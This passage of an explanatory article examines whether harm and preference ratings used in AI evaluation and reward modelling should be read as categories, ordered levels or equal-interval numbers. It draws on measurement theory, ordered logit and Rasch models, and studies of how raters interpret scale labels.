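# Ordinal and categorical readings of rating scales in AI feedback and harm evaluation

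## Rating scales and the three ways to read them

A rating scale is a short row of points on which a person records a judgement. Developers of language models collect these judgements from people, and increasingly from other language models, for two main purposes. In a harm evaluation, researchers use ratings of a system's outputs to reach a verdict on each output or a score for the whole system. In training, developers use ratings to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In both cases, someone must decide whether to average the ratings, divide them into "safe" and "unsafe", or keep them as levels. The right choice depends on what the raters meant by the points they picked.

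Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to lose ten kilograms in two weeks, and the chatbot recommends several days without food and a course of laxatives. Five people rate the answer from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). They give it 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4.

Two people chose 3 but may have meant different things. One may use 3 as a label for danger to physical health, 2 for insults and 1 for bad taste. The other may mean only that the answer is worse than any she would score 2 and less bad than any she would score 4. An analyst who averages the five scores to 2.6 assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, which neither person expressed.

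On a categorical, or nominal, reading of a rating scale, the rater uses the points as labels for kinds of harm. On an ordinal reading, a higher point means more of the same thing, and the steps between points may be any size. On an interval reading, the steps are equal, so averages make sense.

The rating-scale format comes from attitude surveys. *Introducing a Method for Intervals Correction on Multiple Likert Scales* (Lionello, Aletta and colleagues, 2021) defines a Likert scale as an odd number of ordered categories, typically five or seven, running from "strongly disagree" through a neutral midpoint to "strongly agree". Harm scales have ordered points but no statement to agree with, hence the looser name "Likert-type". Lionello and colleagues add that researchers commonly assume the categories are equally spaced because this lets them use more powerful statistical tools.

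### Stevens's levels of measurement

The vocabulary comes from a dispute over whether sensation can be measured, which a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years without agreeing. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that measurement is the assignment of numerals by rule, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. He classified scales by the comparisons an observer can make and by the ways the numerals can be changed without losing the information the scale carries. The table lists the three kinds that matter here, and each row also allows the comparisons and summaries in the rows above it.

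| Reading | Comparison it needs | Renumbering that does no damage | Summaries it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | Same or different | Any swap of labels | Counts, most common point |
| Ordinal | More or less | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Equal or unequal steps | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation |

Stevens's examples were the numbers on football players' shirts (nominal), the hardness of minerals (ordinal) and temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit (interval). His fourth kind, the ratio scale, also lets an observer establish equal ratios, as with length. A 4 would be twice as harmful as a 2 only on a ratio scale. Even if "not harmful" is a true zero, which a ratio scale requires, a harm scale that starts there would also need equal steps.

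*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) states the principle behind the table, which is to use only statistics that survive a change from one legitimate numbering to another. The diet answer, for example, scored 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, with a mean of 2.6. Suppose a second answer scores 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with a mean of 2.8, and so ranks as more harmful. If the top point is then numbered 10 instead of 4, the order of the points is unchanged, so on an ordinal reading the new numbering is equally legitimate. But the diet answer's mean rises to 3.8 while the second answer's stays at 2.8, which reverses the ranking. The median is 3 for both answers under either numbering.

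Stevens wrote that most scales in psychology were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, nobody should take means of them, but he acknowledged that doing so often led to fruitful results. He warned that such means are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Statisticians have disputed his scheme ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that its modern users overlook both the early criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis. It seems safest to use Stevens's table as a guide to what each summary presupposes, and to leave open whether an analyst may ever compute it. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial on ordinal models for psychologists, point out that treating ordinal data as interval overstates the information in them, while treating them as categorical understates it.

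*AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, explicitly adopts the ordinal reading. Its example ranks harms from minor inconvenience (1) to financial loss (2) to bodily harm (3). It argues that raters may well agree on that order and still disagree about whether the two steps are the same size. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) grades medical answers from 0 to 5 in several categories of harm and takes the highest grade as the overall risk, because it treats severity as "ordinal, not additive". The highest grade can be found from the order alone, without assuming the equal steps that a sum would need.

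*SEA-Guard* (2026), which concerns safety filters for Southeast Asia, treats its ratings as an interval scale. It assigns the evenly spaced values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to five labels, from "Safe" to "Harmful", and averages them, weighted by each label's probability. A text with even odds of being "Safe" or "Harmful" therefore scores 0.5, the same as a text that is certainly "Sensitive", the middle label. Scoring these two texts the same is justified only if "Sensitive" lies halfway between "Safe" and "Harmful".

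### Rating one output and comparing two

The scores so far are absolute ratings, in which the rater places a single output on the scale. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In a graded preference, the rater also indicates how much better it is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical labels as "negligibly better", "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better". Numbering them 1 to 4 when the first answer wins and −1 to −4 when the second wins, with 0 for a tie or an unsure rater, makes a nine-point scale.

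A graded preference doesn't show how good or bad either answer is. A rater may find one answer significantly better than another when both are dangerous. Converting absolute ratings into graded preferences requires an assumption about the gaps between scores. If one pair of answers scored 3 and 1 and another pair scored 4 and 2, then under the ordinal reading the scores show which answer in each pair is less harmful, but not whether the two gaps are equal. An analyst who records "two points better" for both pairs is using the interval reading, which treats the gaps as equal.

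The labels of a graded preference can be read in the same three ways. "Significantly better" may mean a larger amount of whatever "slightly better" measures. But a rater could also reserve "significantly" for factual errors and "slightly" for matters of tone, and the two labels would then mark different kinds of difference.

### Raters' own views and written rules

What a 3 means also depends on the rater's task. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, in which raters report their own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply one belief set out in written guidelines. For labelling hate speech, their descriptive prompt is "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and their prescriptive prompt is "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" The descriptive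 approach suits a researcher who wants to know how opinions vary, while a company that must enforce a content policy needs the prescriptive one.

When trained raters disagree about a rule, either someone misapplied it or the rule is unclear, and the designers can fix the problem. When people report their own views, a 1 from one person and a 4 from another may be a real difference of opinion or a mistake, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone. Röttger and colleagues caution that no set of guidelines covers every case, so trained raters still use their own judgement in the cases left out.

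Some projects use both crowd and expert raters on the same material. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) describes how crowd raters from different demographic groups scored these images from 0 to 4 by their own perception, while expert raters followed guidelines and labelled the images only as safe or unsafe. *PluriHarms* (2026) gave its 100 participants still more freedom. They scored 150 prompts from 0 to 100 and interpreted the scores between the labelled points according to their own values.

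Written definitions can lead raters to a categorical reading even when the points are clearly in order. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians classified the possible harm to patients using World Health Organization definitions. The classes run in order from none through mild, moderate and severe to death, but they are also mutually exclusive, and each has its own test. A clinician can apply the test for "mild" (does the patient need more than minimal intervention?) without thinking about the other classes.

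The definitions in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) encourage the same habit. The paper defines moderate harm as manageable with some effort, "very harmful" output as having long-lasting consequences, and "extremely harmful" output as having potentially irreversible ones. These properties usually go together, but a small harm can be irreversible. A rater who matches the harm to the definitions would put it at the top of the scale, while one who judges the amount of harm would put it near the bottom.

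### Latent severity and thresholds

Analysts who treat harm ratings as ordered usually assume that the ratings reflect latent severity, an unobserved amount of harm. Latent severity is a position on a single line, with worse outputs further to the right. Thresholds divide the line into one stretch for each score, so five scores need four thresholds. Bürkner and Vuorre explain the same idea with a survey on public funding of stem-cell research, in which three thresholds divide people's underlying opinion into four answers from "definitely not fund" to "definitely fund".

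The ordered logit model, which Afsharrad and colleagues take as their starting point, adds chance to this picture, since a rater near a threshold could go either way. Write *s* for the latent severity and ζ₀, ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃ for the thresholds, from lowest to highest. The probability of a score of *k* or less is then

P(score ≤ *k*) = σ(ζₖ − *s*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. An output exactly on a threshold therefore has an even chance of falling on either side of it. The probability of a particular score is the difference between two neighbouring values of the formula.

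Suppose the diet answer has severity *s* = 1 and a rater has thresholds at −1, 0, 1 and 2. The chance of a 0 is σ(−2), about 0.12. The chance of a 1 or less is σ(−1), about 0.27, which leaves 0.15 for a score of exactly 1. The chances of a 2, 3 and 4 are about 0.23, 0.23 and 0.27.

These thresholds happen to be evenly spaced, but the model does not require that, which makes it a model of the ordinal reading. Even with equal spacing, the end points differ from the rest, because a 4 covers everything beyond the last threshold, however bad. The model does require the thresholds to be in order, because the formula would give a score of 2 a negative probability if ζ₂ lay below ζ₁. Fitting the model therefore cannot show whether raters treat the points as ordered. To test that, researchers use adjacent-category Rasch models, whose thresholds can come out in the wrong order. The model also needs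 a single quantity for the thresholds to divide, and there may be none if 1 stands for bad taste and 3 for danger to health.

Afsharrad and colleagues extend the formula to graded preferences by letting *s* be the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. A nine-point scale has eight thresholds.

Two more raters score the same answer, which still has severity 1. Rater A has the thresholds from the example, and each of rater B's thresholds is one unit higher. Rater C's four thresholds are all closely spaced around 1.

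| Rater | Thresholds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 2.0 |

All three raters see the same harm in the answer. A's most likely score is 4 and B's is 0. B shows rater leniency, a tendency to give the same item lower harm scores than other raters do. C nearly always picks one end of the scale or the other on this item. Survey researchers call this an extreme response style when a rater does it regardless of the item. If an evaluator counted scores of 3 and 4 as unsafe, A would call the answer unsafe half the time and B about a quarter of the time.

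An analyst who has only the scores from A and B cannot tell whether B saw less harm in the diet answer or required more harm before moving up a point. The formula contains only the difference between threshold and severity, so raising all of B's thresholds by one has the same effect as lowering the severity B perceives by one. Mishra and colleagues separate the two in their notation. One function turns an item's true severity into the severity a given rater perceives, and another turns perceived severity into a score.

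## How people choose a point on a scale

Raters go through several steps to score harm. In *Rating scales institutionalise a network of logical errors and conceptual problems*, the psychologist Jana Uher (2022) writes that a rater works out what the item and answer options refer to, recalls and weighs the relevant evidence, forms an overall judgement, and then fits that judgement to one of the available points. The scores can lose their order or equal spacing at any of these steps.

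### From reading the item to marking a point

Raters often interpret the same item differently. Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, reports what 112 people understood by "tends to find fault with others", an item from a short personality questionnaire. Some thought it described a condescending person, and some a picky, rigid one. Others thought of low self-esteem, or of someone perfectionist, honest and upright. People had about two meanings in mind on average, and nobody had all of them.

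Harm raters can differ in the same way. When rating the chatbot's diet answer, one rater may think only of the user who asked, while another thinks of any reader with an eating disorder. Each may rank a batch of outputs consistently, but their rankings may differ because they are judging different quantities.

The next step, recalling and weighing evidence, is hardest in the personality questionnaires from which Uher takes most of her examples, because people answering them judge someone's habits from memory. A harm rater has the text on the screen but must still imagine what a reader would do with it. Raters also take shortcuts. Uher cites analyses in which overlap in meaning between questionnaire items accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance usually found in people's ratings. She suggests that people answer an item that seems repetitive by its likeness to earlier ones rather than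 thinking afresh. A harm rater reading a fortieth answer about weight loss may well do the same and repeat the score they gave the last few. That would blur small differences in severity but not reverse them.

Scores can reverse a rater's ranking at the last step, when she fits a judgement to a point on the scale. Uher observes that people chat far more than they shout, so "often" means a different rate for each. A person who chats "rarely" and shouts "often" may still chat more times a week than he shouts. Similarly, a harm rater who compares insults with other insults, and medical advice with other medical advice, could give a vicious insult a 4 and a dosing error a 2 while believing that the error is worse. Her scores would follow her ranking only within each topic.

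### Uher's argument for a categorical reading

Uher goes further and doubts that raters see an order in the answers. Researchers usually number the answers on an agreement scale from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". In the 2025 paper she asks why "agree" (4) should count as more of anything than "disagree" (2), when agreeing and disagreeing are different ideas. The middle answer, "neither agree nor disagree" (3), is even harder to place, because people also choose it when they have no opinion or think the item does not apply. She concludes that raters interpret the answers as different in kind, "not as reflecting order or interval relations".

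Uher is more cautious in her 2022 paper. She grants that "strongly agree" may well indicate more agreement than "agree", and doubts the order only across the middle of the scale. She also objects to averaging answers, because one "strongly disagree" and one "strongly agree" average to 3, as do two answers of "neither", though the first pair may come from a person with a split opinion and the second from a person with no opinion.

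There is little evidence of how raters read the answer options. On this point the 2025 paper cites only Uher's own earlier work, which traces back to *Quantitative Data From Rating Scales* (Uher, 2018). Its main evidence is an unpublished study in which 78 people judged the personality of a film's protagonist on a five-point agreement scale and explained their answers. Uher gives the results for one item, "is outgoing, sociable". Only 10.7 per cent of the explanations showed a rater weighing several pieces of evidence, which is what researchers commonly assume raters do. About 15 per cent rested on a single instance, such as a first impression. Most of the others, 67.7 per cent of the total, gave reasons such as too little evidence, or behaviour that seemed staged or forced by the situation. Raters also gave the same reason for ticking different boxes.

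These explanations show why people ticked a box, but not whether they thought one box stood for more than another. A rater who ticks "neither" for lack of evidence can still take "agree" to mean a more sociable person than "disagree" does. One of Uher's own examples fits an ordinal reading quite well. In it, a rater who is unsure whether what she saw is relevant chooses a 3, and a rater who saw a clear sign of unsociability chooses a 2. But the 3 then mixes middling sociability with doubt about the evidence.

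*Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* (Uher, Arnulf and colleagues, 2025) repeats the categorical claim that raters see no order, in a part that sets out Uher's own research. Paul Barrett, another of the twelve authors, takes a milder view in the same paper. He thinks it most reasonable to assume that people can judge partial orders, in which some levels can be ranked and others cannot, or classes with somewhat fuzzy boundaries. Uher (2023) writes in *What's wrong with rating scales?* that nobody has yet developed a general theory of how raters produce quantitative data. Given how little is known, stating flatly that raters see no order goes beyond the evidence.

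The argument also applies less well to harm scales than to agreement scales. A scale from "not harmful" to "completely harmful" has no counterpart to "disagree", and all its points are degrees of harm, just as "agree" and "strongly agree" are degrees of agreement. The argument applies better to graded preferences than to harm scales, because the two halves of the nine-point scale stand for preferences for different answers, and its 0 covers both ties and unsure raters.

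### Asking people what the labels mean

A more direct approach is to ask people where the labels belong. Knutsson, Rydström and colleagues (2010) did this in *Interpretation of response categories in patient-reported rating scales*. Their participants, in Sweden, were 51 people with Parkinson's disease and 36 people without a neurological disorder; the average age in both groups was 66. The researchers chose 21 labels from questionnaires used with Parkinson's patients. Each participant saw the labels one at a time, in random order, each with a new 100-millimetre line, and marked where the label belonged on the line. The ends of the line read "never" and "always" for labels of frequency, "not at all" and "extremely" for intensity, and "totally disagree" and "completely agree" for agreement. To explain the task, the researchers used the word "warm" and a line from "ice cold" to "boiling hot".

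The table gives the results for all 87 people, in millimetres from the left end.

| Label | Average position | Middle half of answers | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequency** | | | |
| Seldom | 25.3 | 14–31 | 3–72 |
| Occasionally | 30.8 | 15–40 | 4–82 |
| A little of the time | 33.7 | 21–46 | 7–75 |
| Some of the time | 44.7 | 33–54.5 | 15–81 |
| Sometimes | 45.9 | 33–52 | 14–91 |
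| A good bit of the time | 71.1 | 67–82 | 5–98 |
| Often | 74.7 | 70–83 | 32–98 |
| Most of the time | 76.8 | 71–89 | 21–99 |
| **Intensity** | | | |
| A little bit | 21.9 | 11–28 | 2–76 |
| Slightly | 24.0 | 14–27 | 2–78 |
| Somewhat | 29.8 | 17–37.5 | 2–83 |
| Moderately | 42.1 | 31.8–50.2 | 6–86 |
| Quite a bit | 73.5 | 66–81 | 38–96 |
| A lot | 73.7 | 69–82 | 24–99 |
| **Agreement** | | | |
| Disagree | 15.5 | 2–19 | 0–81 |
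| Mostly false | 28.0 | 16–34 | 4–84 |
| Don't know | 38.9 | 24–50 | 2–84 |
| Do not agree or disagree | 43.2 | 41–52 | 0–71 |
| Mostly true | 70.7 | 63–81 | 32–94 |
| Agree | 78.3 | 64–95 | 13–100 |
| Strongly agree | 86.7 | 82.5–99 | 22–100 |

On average, participants placed the labels in the order that a speaker of the language would expect, even though they never saw them side by side. The spacing, however, was uneven. No label of any type averaged between 46 and 70 millimetres, so a scale built from these words has a large gap just above the middle. Knutsson and colleagues give the example of a well-known Parkinson's questionnaire whose three inner answers are "occasionally", "sometimes" and "often". These averaged 30.8, 45.9 and 74.7 millimetres, so the second step is about twice as long as the first.

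A typical harm scale could use the intensity labels "not at all", "slightly", "moderately", "quite a bit" and "extremely". Numbering them 0 to 4 puts "moderately" exactly halfway, but the participants put it at 42 on their line. Suppose two raters both call one output "moderately" harmful, while another output gets one "slightly" and one "quite a bit". With the 0 to 4 numbering, both outputs average 2, but on the participants' line the first would average 42 and the second nearly 49.

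Knutsson and colleagues also searched the 21 labels for sets that would make evenly spaced scales of three, four, five or six points. They found none, even after allowing for the margin of error around each average. The best candidate was a six-point agreement scale, on which three of the four inner labels were close enough to the positions needed for even spacing.

Several labels were near-duplicates. The average positions of "quite a bit" and "a lot" were 0.2 millimetres apart, so a scale that used both as separate steps would rely on a distinction that people do not make on average. Individuals disagreed widely about single labels, with one person putting "moderately" at 6 and another at 86. The researchers found no significant differences between patients and controls, or by age or education, although with 87 people they could have missed small ones.

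The results for the middle of the agreement scale partly support Uher's argument and partly count against it. Of the 87 participants, 34 had trouble with "Don't know", and Knutsson and colleagues recommend keeping it off the scale. Only one or two had trouble with "Do not agree or disagree". The middle half of the answers for that label spanned 11 millimetres, the narrowest range of all 21 labels, while "agree" had the widest, at 31.

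The researchers acknowledge limits to the study. The wordings were Swedish, and participants judged the labels with no question attached, although the meaning of a frequency word depends on what it describes. The researchers also fixed the end labels at 0 and 100 without testing them.

A more serious problem is that a line with "never" at one end and "always" at the other already presents the labels as amounts. People who know the language can place "often" to the right of "seldom" whether or not they think of amounts when they fill in a questionnaire. Similarly, a harm rater could agree, if asked, that danger to health is worse than bad taste, and still use 3 and 1 only as names for those two problems. The experiment therefore shows that people can put the labels in order, but not that they use this order while rating. The averages also don't show how many individuals put all the labels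 in the same order.

### Inferring the spacing from answers

Mossi, Ingusci and colleagues (2019), in *QUASUS*, surveyed 1,365 parents at 16 Italian schools, who rated 35 aspects of their child's school on six points from "extremely dissatisfied" to "extremely satisfied". The researchers counted how often parents chose each point for each aspect, then applied correspondence analysis, a method for mapping the associations in a table of counts. Two points on the scale lie close together on the map if parents used them for much the same aspects, in similar proportions, and far apart if they used them for different ones.

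In a correspondence analysis of parents' answers, the six points of the satisfaction scale were nearly equally spaced, except that "extremely dissatisfied" lay further out than the rest. "Fairly satisfied" fell close to the centre, and Mossi and colleagues think that parents used it as a midpoint because the scale had none. Correspondence analysis treats the points as unordered categories, so the even spacing comes from the answers rather than from an assumption of the method.

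That is some evidence that raters treat the points as steps. But the researchers inferred the distances from which answers each aspect received, and different questions might have produced different distances. Layout may also explain part of the contrast with the Swedish study. Parents saw six answers together as a scale, which perhaps encouraged them to spread their answers evenly, while the Swedish participants judged each label alone. Other analyses of real answers have found problems in the middle of the scale. *Validity of personality measurement in adults with anxiety disorders* reports disordered thresholds involving "neutral" and "agree" on two personality scales, although on one of those scales people who chose higher points still had more of the trait on average.

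### Printed numbers and neighbouring items

Many scales have numbers beside the words, and the numbers can change what the words mean. In *Rating Scales: Numeric Values May Change the Meaning of Scale Labels*, Schwarz, Knäuper and colleagues (1991) asked German adults how successful they had been in life. Everyone used an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", numbered from 0 to 10 for some people and from −5 to 5 for others. Of those given the 0 to 10 scale, 34 per cent chose a point from 0 to 5, but only 13 per cent of the others chose one of the matching points, from −5 to 0.

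Schwarz and colleagues explain the gap by what the lowest number suggests. People take "not at all successful" to mean an absence of success when it is numbered 0, but failure when it is numbered −5. The points are ordered on both versions of the scale, but a 2 on the first and a −3 on the second mean different things, even though each is the third point from the bottom. Raters using a harm scale numbered from −5 to 5 might similarly take its lowest point to mean that an output does good.

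The other items in a batch matter too. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, which he set out in *Category Judgment: A Range-Frequency Model* (1965), says that people judge an item by two comparisons with the items around it. One is its position in the range between the mildest and the most extreme item. The other is its rank, or the share of the other items that fall below it. The judgement is a weighted average of the two:

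J = *w*R + (1 − *w*)F

Here R is the position in the range and F is the rank, both running from 0 to 1, and *w* is the weight on the range, often about one half.

Suppose we could measure severity from 0 to 10 and the diet answer scored 5. One rater sees it in a mostly mild batch, with severities 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, and another sees it in a mostly severe batch, with severities 0, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Multiplying J by 4 converts it to the 0 to 4 scale.

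| Output | Batch | R | F | J | 4 × J | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet answer, severity 5 | Mostly mild | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Diet answer, severity 5 | Mostly severe | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Another output, severity 7 | Mostly severe | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 2.2 | 2 |

The diet answer gets a 3 in the mild batch and a 1 in the other. The output with severity 7 is worse than the diet answer, but its rating of 2 is lower than that 3. Under the theory, ratings within a batch never reverse the order of severity, because a more severe item has both a higher position and a higher rank. But comparing ratings between batches is unsafe, even on an ordinal reading.

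Parducci found shifts of this kind in moral judgements, which are fairly close to harm ratings. In *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968), he reported that students judged the same misdeeds more leniently when the others on the list were serious. Such shifts are hard to explain on a purely categorical reading, because a rater who used 3 to mean danger to physical health would give the diet answer a 3 in either batch.

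### Response styles across countries

Response styles, such as a preference for the ends of the scale, can differ between countries. *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) illustrates this with three imaginary countries and a nine-point question about love. People in country B feel more love on average than people in country A, but they use the middle points for a wider range of feeling, so people in both countries answer 6. People in country C feel as much love as those in B but favour the outer points, so they answer 8.

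Ulitzsch and colleagues then re-examined a finding by Sorokowski and colleagues (2023), who had reported that average love scores across 45 countries rose with a country's level of development and then fell at the highest levels. They fitted the data twice, first with the same thresholds for every country and then with thresholds that could move further apart or closer together to reflect how strongly people in each country tended to give extreme answers. The coefficient for the curve shrank from −0.06 (95 per cent interval −0.10 to −0.02) to −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.01), and the second interval includes zero.

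The adjustment weakened the finding without overturning it, since most of the new interval still lies below zero. Ulitzsch and colleagues say only that the curve may plausibly come from differences in scale use. They add that other corrections for response styles rest on different assumptions, and advise researchers to try several.

Response styles distort averages and comparisons between groups more than the order of one rater's scores, since a higher point still means more to that rater. When a harm evaluation recruits people from several countries, a difference between the countries' average scores may reflect how people habitually use the scale as much as what they think of the harm.

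### Ratings and later behaviour

In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) found that ratings help predict what people go on to do, despite the many ways a score can go wrong. They used yearly surveys that went back to the same people in Britain, Germany and Australia, with 20 to 34 years of data from each country. Respondents rated their satisfaction with their housing, partner, job and health, from 1 to 7 in Britain and from 0 to 10 in the other two countries. Kaiser and Oswald then checked who moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital the following year.

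In all three countries and all four areas of life, people who gave higher scores were less likely to leave. The probability of leaving fell at nearly every step up the scale, mostly in a nearly straight line, though separation from a partner in Britain was the main exception. The pattern held when the researchers compared each person's scores with the same person's scores in other years, so a fixed habit, such as always favouring high numbers, cannot explain it.

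Kaiser and Oswald also compared the single satisfaction score with a set of social and economic variables, including income, education and marital status. The score predicted behaviour better in 9 of 12 cases, though the margins were often tiny. For moving house in Germany, the models explained 9.1 per cent of the variation with the satisfaction score and 8.9 per cent with the other variables. In Australia, the other variables did better, at 22.0 per cent against 19.5. Both sets of models also included age and each person's stable tendencies, so none of these percentages reflects the effect of the score alone.

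This is good evidence that people use numbered satisfaction scales in order. If the points were mere labels, there would be no reason for departures to fall so steadily from one point to the next. It is weaker evidence that the steps are equal, because a straight line between score and departure would show this only if the chance of leaving also fell evenly with satisfaction itself, which nobody can observe. There is also less evidence about the lower points, because most answers were high, between 7 and 10 in most of the German and Australian data.

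The spacing matters a good deal to economists. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) showed that an analyst can almost always reverse a ranking of two groups by average happiness by stretching parts of the underlying scale, without changing the order of anyone's answers. Kaiser and Oswald's near-straight lines make more extreme stretching look less plausible, but do not rule it out. Kaiser and Oswald say it remains unknown how people choose their numbers so consistently.

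Uher (2025) accepts that ratings can have predictive power but denies that they are measurements. She compares them to the price of apples. A shop's scales measure the apples' weight, which is a property of the fruit, whereas the price is a number that people set for their own purposes and change with supply and demand. Prices still have an order, so a customer can tell which bag costs more without knowing how the shop sets them. Similarly, a harm score could fail Uher's test for measurement and still rank outputs from less to more harmful.

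## Testing whether scale points are ordered

The ordered logit model assumes that the scale points are in order, so testing the order requires a different model. Rasch models compare neighbouring points one pair at a time. Other models estimate the order of the points, or the spacing between them, from the answers.

### The many-facet Rasch model

In the late 1980s Michael Linacre extended the Rasch models to assessments that depend on judges. His many-facet model separates what a score owes to the output, to the question and to the rater:

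log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

- pₖ is the probability that the rater gives a score of *k*, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next score down. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds between them.
- θ is the latent severity of the output.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. A comment must be far more hateful before raters agree that it calls for genocide than before they call it disrespectful, so the genocide question has a higher δ.
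- α is rater leniency. Rasch papers usually call it "severity", although a rater with a high α gives lower scores.
- τₖ is the threshold between *k* − 1 and *k*.

Suppose the chatbot's diet answer has a severity of 1, δ and α are 0, and the threshold between 2 and 3 is 0.5. The logarithm of the odds of a 3 rather than a 2 is then 0.5, so a rater choosing between them picks 3 about 62 per cent of the time. A more lenient rater, with an α of 1, picks 3 about 38 per cent of the time.

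The output's position for one rater and one question is λ = θ − δ − α. Each threshold is the value of λ at which two neighbouring scores are equally likely. Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, stresses that these thresholds are conditional, because each describes a rater whose answer is already one of those two scores. Thresholds in a Rasch model need not rise with the scale points, unlike those in the ordered logit model, each of which separates all the lower scores from all the higher ones.

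### Reversed thresholds

In *DRIVE-T*, Locoro, Golia and Falessi (2025) asked seven experts to rate the difficulty of 44 test questions about charts on a six-point scale. They then estimated the scale's five thresholds and found a reversal among them.

| Neighbouring points | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Very easy, fairly easy | −1.54 |
| Fairly easy, middle easy | −0.33 |
| Middle easy, middle difficult | 0.16 |
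| Middle difficult, fairly difficult | 0.88 |
| Fairly difficult, very difficult | 0.83 |

The thresholds rise until the last one, which is slightly lower than the one before it. "Fairly difficult" lies between these two thresholds. It is more likely than "middle difficult" only when λ is above 0.88, and more likely than "very difficult" only when λ is below 0.83. No value of λ meets both conditions, so "fairly difficult" is never the most likely answer, however hard the question. The same is true of any scale point between two reversed thresholds.

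A scale point that is never the most likely answer can still be common. When λ is 0.855, halfway between the reversed thresholds, the formula gives "fairly difficult" a probability of 26.8 per cent and each of its neighbours 27.5 per cent. A wider reversal makes the middle point less likely. When Locoro and colleagues later gave some of the questions to high-school students, one question with three scoring levels had thresholds of 1.50 and −1.50, so its middle level never has a probability above about 10 per cent.

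Locoro and colleagues suggest that the experts had trouble telling "fairly difficult" from "very difficult". When the researchers merged the two highest points and the two lowest, the thresholds of the resulting four-point scale rose in order. But the experts are very unlikely to have been confused about which label meant more difficulty, because their instructions defined "fairly difficult" as a 6 to 29 per cent chance of a right answer and "very difficult" as 0 to 5 per cent. The reversal is also only 0.05 and rests on just 308 ratings, so it may be due to chance.

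### The dispute over what a reversal means

David Andrich, who introduced the Rasch rating scale model in 1978, treats reversed thresholds as evidence that the points are not working in their intended order. If a 3 stands for a level of harm between 2 and 4, there should be a range of severity where 3 is the most likely score. On this view, an analyst who finds no such range should look for the cause in the wording or the raters before using the scores.

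Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012) dispute this inference. According to Tutz (2019), in *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?*, they call points ordered if the average score rises with the latent quantity. In a Rasch model it always does, whatever the thresholds. Reversed thresholds then mean only that raters use one point less often than its neighbours.

Tutz objects that using an average score means assuming equal steps between scale points. He prefers a definition, also used by Adams and colleagues, that relies only on the order of the points. For any two points, the odds of choosing the higher over the lower must rise with the latent quantity. Rasch models meet this definition too, because raising θ by 1 adds 1 to the log odds of choosing the higher of any two neighbouring points, whatever the thresholds are.

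García-Pérez (2017) compared Rasch models with models of the ordered logit type, which define "threshold" differently, so a rater can have ordered thresholds of one type and reversed thresholds of the other. Rater C from the earlier comparison of three raters, for example, had closely spaced ordered logit thresholds and nearly always gave the diet answer a 0 or a 4. To reproduce C's probabilities for all five scores with λ set to 0, the Rasch thresholds would have to be 2.9, −0.7, 0.7 and −2.9. These are badly disordered, even though C keeps all five points in order and only has narrow intervals for the inner ones.

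Rising thresholds don't prove that the scale points are ordered either. Suppose raters ignore the outputs and pick the five points at random, in fixed proportions of 5, 20, 40, 25 and 10 per cent. All the outputs then have the same λ, and setting it to 0 gives thresholds of −1.39, −0.69, 0.47 and 0.92. These rise because the raters favour the middle of the scale, even though the scores are unrelated to harm.

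Adams, Wu and Wilson therefore seem to be right that disordered thresholds do not show that raters misorder the points. Andrich's advice to investigate is still sensible, because a wide reversal marks a point that raters seldom use, possibly because its label is unclear. To find out whether raters misorder that point, an analyst can compare the average severity of the outputs at each score. If raters treat 3 as milder than 2, the outputs scored 3 should be less severe on average than those scored 2.

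Merging points is the usual remedy, but Tutz explains that a Rasch model that holds for the original points does not generally hold after some of them are merged, because each threshold described a choice between two particular points. The ordered logit model still holds after a merger, which simply removes one of its thresholds. Ordered thresholds on a shortened scale are therefore weak evidence that raters would use the shorter scale any better.

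### Estimating the order from the answers

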